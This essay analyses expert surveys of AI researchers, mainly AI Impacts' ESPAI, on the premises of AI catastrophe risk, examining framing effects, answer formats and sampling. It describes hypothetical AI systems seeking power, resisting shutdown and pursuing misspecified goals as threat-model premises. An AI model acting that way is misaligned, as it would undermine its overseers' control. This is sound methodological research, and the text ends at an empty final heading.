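# Framing effects, response rates and sampling bias in surveys of AI researchers on the premises of AI risk

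## What the surveys ask and where agreement seems to fall

Surveys about AI risk ask people who publish in AI research two kinds of question. Some questions ask how likely it is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Others ask about the separate claims people use to argue that it will, for example that AI systems will end up with the wrong goals, or that they will seek power. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, people quote the figures on catastrophe most. The answers on the separate claims get less notice, but they seem to show which part of the argument researchers doubt.

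### The argument in steps

People state the argument for catastrophe in many versions. The survey's questions fit a chain of six claims.

1. Human-level AI is feasible. Engineers can build machines that do everything human workers do.
2. Progress may then accelerate. Once AI systems do most research, including research on AI, each improvement helps to produce the next.
3. Systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Designers have to specify an objective, and if they leave out something people care about, a capable system may sacrifice it.
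4. Such systems may seek power. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on, so a system can have reason to seek power without valuing it for its own sake.
5. The result could be catastrophic, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
6. The problem deserves priority now, ahead of other work that researchers could do.

A premise item is a survey question about one step of this chain, as opposed to a question about the overall probability of catastrophe. A small calculation shows why anyone would want premise items. Take a researcher who assumes that human-level AI will exist and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If acceleration, wrong goals, power-seeking and a catastrophic result all have to happen, her 5% is a product of four conditional probabilities, each the chance that a step holds given that the earlier ones do:

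P(catastrophe | human-level AI) = p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

She reaches about 5% if she has mild doubts about all four steps and gives each 47%, or if she gives three steps 90% and strongly objects to the other, giving it 7%. (Multiplying the steps oversimplifies the real argument, since a catastrophe could happen without any acceleration, and few people arrive at their estimate this way.) Premise items are supposed to distinguish the two cases by showing where agreement falls, meaning the step at which the share of researchers who accept the claim drops markedly.

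### The survey series and its terms

ESPAI had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All of them had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts kept most questions almost identical between surveys and added some new ones, including a question about power-seeking in 2023.

Much of the questionnaire relies on two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when every occupation can be fully automated by machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents should consider only what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts the machines.

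To cover more topics while keeping its 2023 survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents each. This is why, out of 2,778 respondents, 299 answered one premise item and 2,704 answered another.

The sampling frame is the list from which a survey's organisers choose whom to invite, here people who recently published at a few venues. Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person does not take the survey at all, as with about 85% of those AI Impacts reached in 2023. Item nonresponse occurs when a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it. This was rare in 2023, when on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Both produce nonresponse bias if those who answer hold different views from those who do not. A question that the software never showed to a respondent counts as neither.

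A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by asking the same question in different ways. Researchers look for it with a split-ballot test, in which they give random groups different wordings and compare the answers. A likely example is the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by jobs. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116.

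### One result for each step

The table's figures come from the 2023 survey, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and, in more detail, on AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The wrong-goals step has a second row because the survey asked how hard the problem is as well as how important.

| Step | Question in brief | Answer scale | Result in 2023 | Respondents |
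|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is feasible | When will machines do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers"? | Three pairs of a year and a probability | Even chance by 2047 (all answers combined) | 1,714 |
| Progress accelerates | Intelligence explosion: "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" | Five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100% | Median "about even chance" | 299 |
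| Systems get the wrong goals | Russell's argument: does it point "at an important problem"? | Five options, from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field" | 41% "very important", 13% "among the most important" | 1,322 |
| Wrong goals, difficulty | How hard is Russell's problem compared with other problems in AI? | Five options, from "much easier" to "much harder" | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" | 1,274 |
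| Systems seek power | Will at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 "take actions to attain power"? | Probability bands, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | Median below "even chance", alone among eleven traits | 649–667 (range over the eleven traits) |
| The result is catastrophic | If HLMI exists, how probable is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction"? | Percentages for five outcomes, adding to 100% | Median 5% | 2,704 |
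| The problem has priority now | How valuable is work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Five options, from "much less" to "much more" valuable | 39% "as valuable", 31% more, 30% less | 1,321 |

The first row gives an average forecast, not the share of respondents who agree with a claim. Respondents did not have to say whether human-level AI is possible. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Individual forecasts vary widely, but an average that reaches 50% within 24 years is hard to reconcile with the view that most researchers think human-level AI is infeasible.

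Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was "about even chance", with 29% of answers higher and 47% lower. AI Impacts asked other random groups two related questions. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years (298 answers). For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty (282 answers). Respondents therefore mostly expect a dramatic acceleration eventually, but doubt that it will come quickly. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence.

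The wrong-goals questions come after a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that an AI system's objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that a system optimising an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. If people care about any of those things, the outcome can be very bad. Russell sums this up as "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Of the respondents, 86% thought the problem was important to some degree, including 32% who called it "moderately important". Another 9% said it was not an important problem, and 5% said it was not a real one.

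That is the highest agreement in the table, but Russell also says in the passage that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, so people who endorsed the problem had also read a version of the power-seeking claim. Endorsing the problem also doesn't necessarily mean sharing the public's alarm. Of the 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

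The power-seeking result comes from questions about what at least some leading AI systems will be like in 2043. AI Impacts listed eleven traits that bear on risk, and the median answer was "even chance" or higher for all except "take actions to attain power". Grace and colleagues describe this trait as arguably the most sinister on the list, and as key to Joseph Carlsmith's prominent 2022 argument for extinction-level danger. They also report that respondents reached no consensus on this trait.

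A median below "even chance" means that at least half of those who answered chose a lower band. For the intelligence-explosion argument, 47% did. One median is below "even chance" and the other is not, but the medians alone cannot show whether the two shares differ by a few percentage points or by thirty.

The figure in the catastrophe row is low, at 5%, but the step claims only that the result *could* be catastrophic, and a person who gives human extinction a 5% chance has accepted that. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and the mean was 9%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that three further questions, which named extinction or permanent disempowerment directly, had medians of 5% or 10%. Whether these answers count as agreement depends on the threshold a reader chooses.

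On priority, 31% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem more valuable than other AI research, 30% thought it less valuable, and the largest group thought it equally valuable. Agreement was stronger on importance and difficulty, with 54% calling the problem at least "very important" and 57% calling it harder than other problems. But the same survey also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to the present, and of 1,329 respondents 70% said "more" or "much more", against 8% who said "less" or "much less". If this question were used for the last row of the table, agreement would not appear to fall there. The first question compares work on Russell's problem with other AI research, while the second compares a broad category of safety research with its current level of support. A researcher can consistently want more safety research of many kinds and see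 no special case for this one problem.

### The other three surveys

Many researchers already doubted rapid acceleration in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of those asked that year thought the intelligence-explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, the same share as in 2023, and 50% gave it a less than even chance. The median probabilities of a dramatic technological speed-up were also the same as in 2023, at 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

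The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

Attitudes to Russell's wrong-goals problem changed more. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated it as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than respondents in 2016 had. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The forecast date for HLMI barely moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey (2059 in the preliminary summary, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*), but the 2023 survey's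 forecast was thirteen years earlier.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio gives the main figures. The dates for an even chance of each milestone moved earlier again, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, leaving a 56-year gap between two milestones that sound much alike. On the general question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the mean among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%, with 51% putting the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median and number of answers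 and rounds the mean to 18%.

Three of the 2024 results relate indirectly to the steps on wrong goals and priority. Respondents were asked how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserve. For the two scenarios involving AI with wrongly set goals, 46% and 43% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted, compared with 83% for the spread of false information and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. Seventy-two percent supported more safety research. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The scenario question is a poor substitute for asking about a premise directly, since a respondent may be concerned because a scenario is likely or because it would be terrible.

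Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania reports 2024 figures for the intelligence-explosion argument, Russell's problem or power-seeking. The pattern across the steps is therefore based on the 2023 answers, which were given before the median estimate for extinction doubled.

### The claim to test

A reader of the table will probably come away with the simple impression that researchers expect human-level AI but are split on whether it will set off an explosion of progress. On this reading, most agree that wrongly specified goals are an important and difficult problem, but they hesitate to accept that AI systems will seek power and see no reason to work on this problem ahead of other problems.

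If this is right, further evidence for misaligned goals will persuade few researchers who are not already persuaded, and the remaining disagreement is about what systems with such goals would do and how soon anyone needs to act. This reading would also give some support to those who think the argument for catastrophe fails at the power-seeking premise, since people who know the technology would be accepting the earlier premises but doubting that one.

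The account compares rows, so no single row can support it. Importance ratings, probability bands and free percentages have no common unit, and the number of respondents per row ranges from 299 to 2,704. An error confined to one row is also a bigger problem for the account than one that affects every row equally. If worried researchers were more willing to take the survey, and this raised agreement by the same amount on every question, each figure would be too high but the order of the steps would not change. But if the wording of the power-seeking question lowered its answers, or the wording about Russell's argument raised those answers, the fall between them could come from the questionnaire even if researchers' views on the two steps were much the same.

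## Randomised comparisons of question wording

A split-ballot test randomly assigns each respondent one wording of a question, so the groups should contain about the same mix of optimists, pessimists and people who are not paying attention. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference. The comparison is fair even in an unrepresentative sample. If worried researchers were keener to take part, for example, both groups contain too many of them.

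The part played by luck is easy to calculate. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members give a certain answer, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 650 people in each group and shares near one half, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a test of that size will often miss a smaller effect.

A clear difference between the answers to two wordings doesn't show which wording comes closer to what people believe, or whether they had a settled belief before being asked. Its cause can be identified only if the two versions differ in a single respect. Several of AI Impacts' comparisons meet that condition, but the best-known one does not.

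### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The cleanest comparison is on the first step, the feasibility of human-level AI. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats, which they kept throughout the survey. It gave one group three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in how many years HLMI would be that likely to be feasible. It gave the other group three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and asked how likely HLMI was to be feasible by each. Both formats cover the same forecast, so someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of being feasible within 20 years should answer "20 years" for 50% in the first format and "50%" for 20 years in the second.

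In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 837 respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, in 2057. The 875 who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away, in 2040. Fixed years had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues explain that they weight the formats equally because they do not know which is more accurate. That is reasonable, but it makes 2047 partly a product of the survey's design, since using one format alone would have moved the date seven years earlier or ten years later.

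Some of the gap may come from the curve-fitting. If a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40, researchers have to extrapolate from a fitted curve to find the date by which she would give it a 50% chance. In the other format, she would have had to state that date herself. The problem is slightly worse for HLMI because the last date in its question is 40 years away, compared with 50 for other milestones. AI Impacts introduced this difference by mistake in an earlier survey and kept it for consistency.

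The difference between 2040 and 2057 matters little to the argument about catastrophe, because both dates put an even chance of human-level AI within a few decades. The format effect is also too small to explain the change over time, since even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, is shorter than the 37-year forecast from both formats combined in 2022.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is much larger. At the 50% mark, it was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, when 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 others forecast FAOL. At the 10% mark, the 2023 gap was only ten years, with HLMI at 2027 and FAOL at 2037.

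If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the 69-year gap between their forecasts is one of the largest wording effects in any survey of experts. Grace and colleagues say that insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, and that they do not know what accounts for it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique of another survey of AI experts, is less cautious and attributes the gap to "essentially just" replacing the word "tasks" with "occupations". One of that survey's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent.

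The two questions differed in more than their definitions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a war or a long halt to research should therefore give a later date for FAOL, even if she sees no difference between tasks and jobs. Before giving a date for all jobs, the FAOL group also forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and forecast a date for it. Thinking about such an occupation first is likely to lead a person to give a later date for all jobs.

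Grace and colleagues suggest two more possible explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may take full automation to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. The curve-fitting also matters more here, because the fitted curve reaches a 50% chance of FAOL at 93 years, while respondents asked about fixed years gave no probabilities beyond 50 years.

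To separate these causes, AI Impacts would have to vary independently whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the assumption about disruption, and whether it comes with the questions on single jobs. Randomly dividing the 2,488 people who forecast HLMI or FAOL in 2023 into the eight resulting groups would have put about 310 in each, enough to detect an effect measured in decades. The existing comparison shows that something in the FAOL block makes forecasts much later, and the word "occupations" is one of several possible causes.

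A third method gives some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate of progress linearly, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. But each projection covers only one research area, and these areas together do not cover everything human workers do.

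On the first step of the argument, researchers seem to expect human-level AI either within their careers or next century, depending on how the question is worded. Neither version's results suggest that most of them think it is impossible.

### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

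| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean (standard deviation) | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% (23.0) | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% (26.0) | 51.4% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% (22.2) | 41.2% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in some places in their published accounts as the share who gave *more* than 10%, and in others as the share who gave 10% or more. The second description must be correct, because the median answer to the inability question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51.4% had given more than 10%.

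These wordings differ in substance, so unequal answers need not be a framing effect, but logic limits how the answers can differ. The second question covers extinction caused by humans losing control of AI systems. This is one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the outcome in the first question. The third question is also a special case of the first, since it covers only catastrophes within 100 years. The answers to the third question were lower than those to the first, which is consistent with this limit, but the answers to the second were higher, which is not.

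Whether they were higher by more than chance depends on the measure. Applying the formula above to the shares, and its equivalent to the means, gives these differences in percentage points, with 95% margins:

| Comparison | Difference in share giving at least 10% | Difference in mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inability minus general | 4.4 ± 4.7 | 3.2 ± 2.3 |
| Inability minus 100 years | 10.2 ± 5.4 | 5.0 ± 2.6 |
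| General minus 100 years | 5.8 ± 4.6 | 1.8 ± 2.1 |

The gap of about ten points between the inability and 100-year wordings is far too large to be due to chance. The gap in shares between the inability and general wordings is less clear, and because the 47% is rounded, it could fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. The means give a better test because they use the full value of each answer, not just where it falls relative to 10%. The mean for the inability wording, which describes a special case of the general one, is 3.2 points higher, a difference that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had only 149 and 162 respondents on these two questions, but its means differed in the same direction, at 15.7% for the general wording and 20.5% for the inability wording. Combining both years gives a difference of about 3.5 points,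 with a margin of error of 2.1.

The inconsistency is probably real but modest, and the medians exaggerate it. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give 10% or more. A difference of four points in that share can therefore double the median. The median on the general question may have doubled between 2023 and 2024 for the same reason, since the mean rose by only about two points.

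The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory in 1994 that helps to explain why a special case can seem likelier. According to their support theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a certain support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability that A rather than B is true is

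s(A) / ( s(A) + s(B) )

If someone unpacks A into explicit parts A₁ and A₂, the parts together tend to have more support than the original phrase:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People tend to give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Reading the list reminds them of causes that the shorter phrase does not name.

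This inequality compares the whole with the sum of its parts, but in the extinction result a single part received a higher number than the whole, which the theory allows but does not require. The same psychology could still be at work, because "inability to control" names a mechanism, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. A deadline of 100 years also narrows the event, but it names no mechanism, and the answers went down. Some respondents may also have read the second question conditionally, taking the loss of control for granted and estimating only whether it would lead to extinction. AI Impacts could distinguish these explanations by giving another random group the general question with several routes to extinction listed, including loss of control and deliberate misuse, and checking whether the answer rises.

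AI Impacts treats the three variants as a robustness check. It argues in its FAQ that if some people give at least 5% to extinction within a century, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version, the whole group must think the overall chance is at least 5%. This is correct for one person with consistent beliefs. But the groups' answers broke the rule that a special case cannot be likelier than the general one, so an answer about the special case is not a safe lower bound on what people would say about the general one. The conclusion still holds, because the median answer to the general question was 5% when AI Impacts asked it directly.

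The direct wordings agree less well with the survey's other question about extinction, which asked about the long-run effects of HLMI. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes and gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%, whereas the mean across the three direct wordings, weighted by the number of respondents, was 16.6%. Nearly everyone who answered one kind of question also answered the other, so the two means come mostly from the same people. Grace and colleagues conclude from the similar medians that extinction or permanent disempowerment probably makes up most of what respondents had in mind under "extremely bad". The means fit that conclusion poorly, because extinction or disempowerment would then have nearly twice the probability of the broader outcome that includes it.

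The two questions cover slightly different events. The first assumes HLMI, while the direct question also covers extinction caused by weaker systems, and a few respondents may not count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. The answer format is a more likely cause of the difference in means. An unsure respondent who starts by spreading probability evenly will begin at 20% when there are five outcomes and at 50% when there are two. AI Impacts did not randomise this comparison and put the direct question last, so question order could also matter. The median of 5% that is usually used for the catastrophe step comes from the format with the lower mean.

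### An extra example of safety research

AI Impacts ran one test on its question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Before the question, it defined such research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and gave four examples: making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and researching policies that maximise the public benefits of AI. In 2023, a random half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about identifying and reducing bias in AI models.

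The extra example made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups' average answers with a Welch t-test (t(1327) = −0.58, p = 0.564). The averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, the result makes an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations unlikely. An effect of that size would change the share who want more priority by roughly five percentage points.

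This null result bears on a common suspicion that many of the 70% who wanted more safety research were thinking of fairness and other present-day problems, not catastrophe. If people with these concerns had been holding back because the definition seemed to exclude such work, mentioning bias should have raised support. But the manipulation was weak, because it added only one item to a list of four that already included interpretability and public policy, and people who regard bias as a safety issue may already have been counting it. A stronger test would give one group only examples about extinction and the other only examples about everyday harms. AI Impacts also did not vary the wording of the question on whether Russell's problem is more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, which was the only version of the priority step with low agreement.

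### Percentages and odds

The largest reported wording effect on estimates of extinction risk comes from outside ESPAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who wrote the tournament report, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100.

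In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, Karger and colleagues gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked participants to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller than the 5% median in the percentage format by a factor of 750,000. Both figures refer to extinction from any cause, although Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as one about risks from AI. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median in the percentage format was 2%.

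The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of answering in odds from the effect of thinking about lightning. The examples may have lowered the estimates. People who have just read about an event with a 1 in 300,000 chance, and who think of extinction as much stranger than lightning, may pick odds far below 1 in 300,000. It is therefore not clear that the low answers show what respondents really believed when they gave higher percentages.

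In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons for doubting that this effect undermines the ESPAI results. To her knowledge, it has appeared only once. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of those answers stood for tiny numbers too. Finally, if examples of rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who think a lot about AI risk should have come across such examples and lowered theirs, yet their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.

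This is a single finding, which is a good reason for caution. The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, and at least half of them entered 5% or more. It assumes that people have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. They may instead have no number in mind and form one from what the question offers, so the same person could sincerely answer 5% in one format and one in several million in another. This would also apply to an answer of 10%. The argument about people who have thought more about the subject fits the ESPAI data, where their median answer to the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But people may think about the subject because it worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

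It would also be wrong to apply the factor of 750,000 to AI researchers. They work with probabilities more than most graduates do, and their answers to the three ESPAI wordings differed by a few points rather than orders of magnitude. But all three wordings asked for percentages, so the similar results don't show how researchers would answer if asked for odds. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to four groups, asking for either percentages or odds, with or without examples. The examples would include some common events.

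The Forecasting Research Institute may publish such a test. In a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, an author of the institute's report on the panel, which repeatedly surveys experts on AI, said that it includes tests of framing and of how it elicits answers, with results to follow. The author also argued that the odds experiment shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than an ordinary framing effect. If that is right, the catastrophe question is the most vulnerable, because respondents can freely enter small numbers. Questions with probability bands are less vulnerable, since a person whose answer moves from 5% to one in a million stays in the lowest band.

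The critique is about a question that offered three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. The critic thought the slow scenario was so advanced that it would raise everyone's expectations. The author replied that "best match" also covers slower progress and that the panellists could understand this. Neither could show how large the effect was, because the question had only one wording.

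### Steps with and without a test

The same is true of most of the premise items in ESPAI. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote new versions of only two existing questions, one on extinction and one on safety research. These and the older comparisons on timing cover the following steps.

| Step | Randomised comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is feasible | Fixed years against fixed probabilities | Even chance in 2057 against 2040 |
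| Human-level AI is feasible | FAOL against HLMI, with other differences | Even chance in 2116 against 2047 |
| Progress accelerates | None of the same claim | |
| Systems get the wrong goals | None | |
| Systems seek power | None | |
| The result is catastrophic | Three extinction wordings | 41% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| The problem has priority now | Safety research with or without bias as an example | No detectable difference |
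| The problem has priority now (value of work on Russell's problem) | None | |

AI Impacts put three questions about acceleration to random groups, but the questions concern different claims, so comparing them cannot show the effect of wording. The randomised wording tests cover only the beginning and end of the argument. The most interesting fall in agreement is between the questions on wrong goals and power-seeking, each of which was asked in only one wording.

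The measured effects vary too much to provide a correction for those two questions. The extra example about bias made no difference, two extinction wordings produced answers ten points apart, and another change in wording doubled the estimated time until HLMI. In the extinction comparison, respondents gave a higher number when the question named a mechanism. Russell's passage explains at length how a system with an incomplete objective could do harm, while the power-seeking item is a five-word phrase. If naming a mechanism also makes a claim more convincing here, some of the fall between the two steps comes from the questionnaire.

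## How the questions on single premises are worded

Measuring the effect of a question's wording requires at least two versions of the question. When there is only one, a reader can still work out which beliefs would lead a person to each answer, and compare the answers with those to related questions. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, but its example is the question on full automation, which is about dates. For most of the premises, the main evidence available about wording effects is the text of the questions.

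### Acceleration

The answers to the three questions on acceleration seem to conflict. The median answer on the intelligence-explosion argument was "about even chance", but the median probability within two years after HLMI was only 20% for a dramatic speed-up and 10% for vastly better machines.

Part of the difference is the time allowed. In the argument, the feedback loop has "less than 5 years", while the question on a speed-up covered periods of two and thirty years, for which the median answers were 20% and 80%. If the probability rises in a straight line between those two points, it reaches 26% at five years. If each doubling of the time adds the same number of percentage points, it reaches 40%. The second assumption seems more natural for a feedback loop, which should have much of its effect early if it works at all.

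The "even chance" is also lower than it sounds. According to AI Impacts' results page, 23% of respondents chose the 0–20% band and 24% chose 21–40%, so the median falls just inside the 41–60% band. If answers are spread evenly within that band, the median is about 43%. That leaves 23 points between the median for the argument and the two-year forecast, and the longer period accounts for 6 to 20 of them.

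Two other differences make the argument easier to accept than the forecast. The argument starts from a world in which AI systems already do nearly all research and development, whereas the forecast only requires HLMI to be feasible. If companies took several years to adopt HLMI, progress might not speed up within two years even if the argument were right. The argument is also only that the loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent can accept it and still doubt that the effect will occur.

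Some respondents may also have accepted the argument because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In an experiment described in Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% chose individuals. In a 1999 review of such experiments, the psychologist Jon Krosnick put the average effect at about ten percentage points.

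A much smaller effect than that would change the headline result on acceleration. Because 47% of respondents chose a band below "about even chance", the median answer would become "unlikely" if just over 3% of all respondents moved down from the middle band. With 299 respondents, sampling error alone is 5.7 percentage points either way.

There are reasons to expect less acquiescence here than in Krosnick's average. He found it more common among people with less education, and this question offered degrees of likelihood rather than "agree" and "disagree". Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of scale in the European Social Survey in 2010 and found that options written for the specific question gave better measurements than agree-disagree scales. Acquiescence may have lifted the median into the middle band, but the longer period and the weaker claim could explain the gap without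 it.

The AI Impacts question on vastly better machines has a different flaw. It defines them as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more skilled than a person would qualify if it cost almost nothing to run. A respondent who thought only about skill would give too low a probability. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked an earlier group of experts about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median answers were 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. The AI Impacts question, which covers *all* professions, had medians of 10% and 50% in 2016, and 10% and 60% in 2023. The thirty-year answers vary with the sample and the definition, but the median expert in all three surveys thought a jump within two years unlikely.

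### Russell's argument

Before the three questions on wrong goals, respondents read Stuart Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, but no reply to it. Schuman and Presser found that mentioning the opposite side, for example by adding "or oppose" to "do you favour", made little difference to answers, but that adding a counterargument often shifted them. A common reply to Russell is that engineers would notice a badly specified objective during testing and correct it. Including that reply would probably have lowered agreement, though the size of the effect is unknown. Russell also co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so his name may have made the argument more persuasive.

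The first question was whether the argument "points at an important problem". This is a weaker claim than saying the argument is correct, and much weaker than saying the problem will lead to catastrophe. The passage is also cautiously worded. Russell writes that a system's objective "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values and that the result "may be highly undesirable". An engineer who has watched a recommendation system maximise clicks at the expense of everything else could call this a very important problem and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

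The answer options also lean towards agreement. Three of the five begin with "Yes", including the middle one, "Yes, a moderately important problem", and two begin with "No". An unsure respondent who picks the middle option counts towards the 86% who accepted that the problem is important. In total, 54% called the problem at least very important, 14% rejected it, and the rest chose the middle option. The "yes" or "no" wording also makes this the premise item most exposed to acquiescence. If Krosnick's ten points applied in full, 76% would still call the problem important to some degree, but only 44% would call it at least very important.

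The passage also makes several claims at once, about what objectives leave out, about self-preservation and about resources. Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it requires one answer to two or more separate matters. In two randomised experiments published in 2020, Natalja Menold compared such questions with versions limited to one of the matters. Average answers differed between the versions, and she concluded that respondents may think of only one part when they answer. A researcher who accepted Russell's point about omitted values but rejected his point about self-preservation could not say so, so the 86% does not measure agreement with the wrong-goals step alone.

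### Power-seeking

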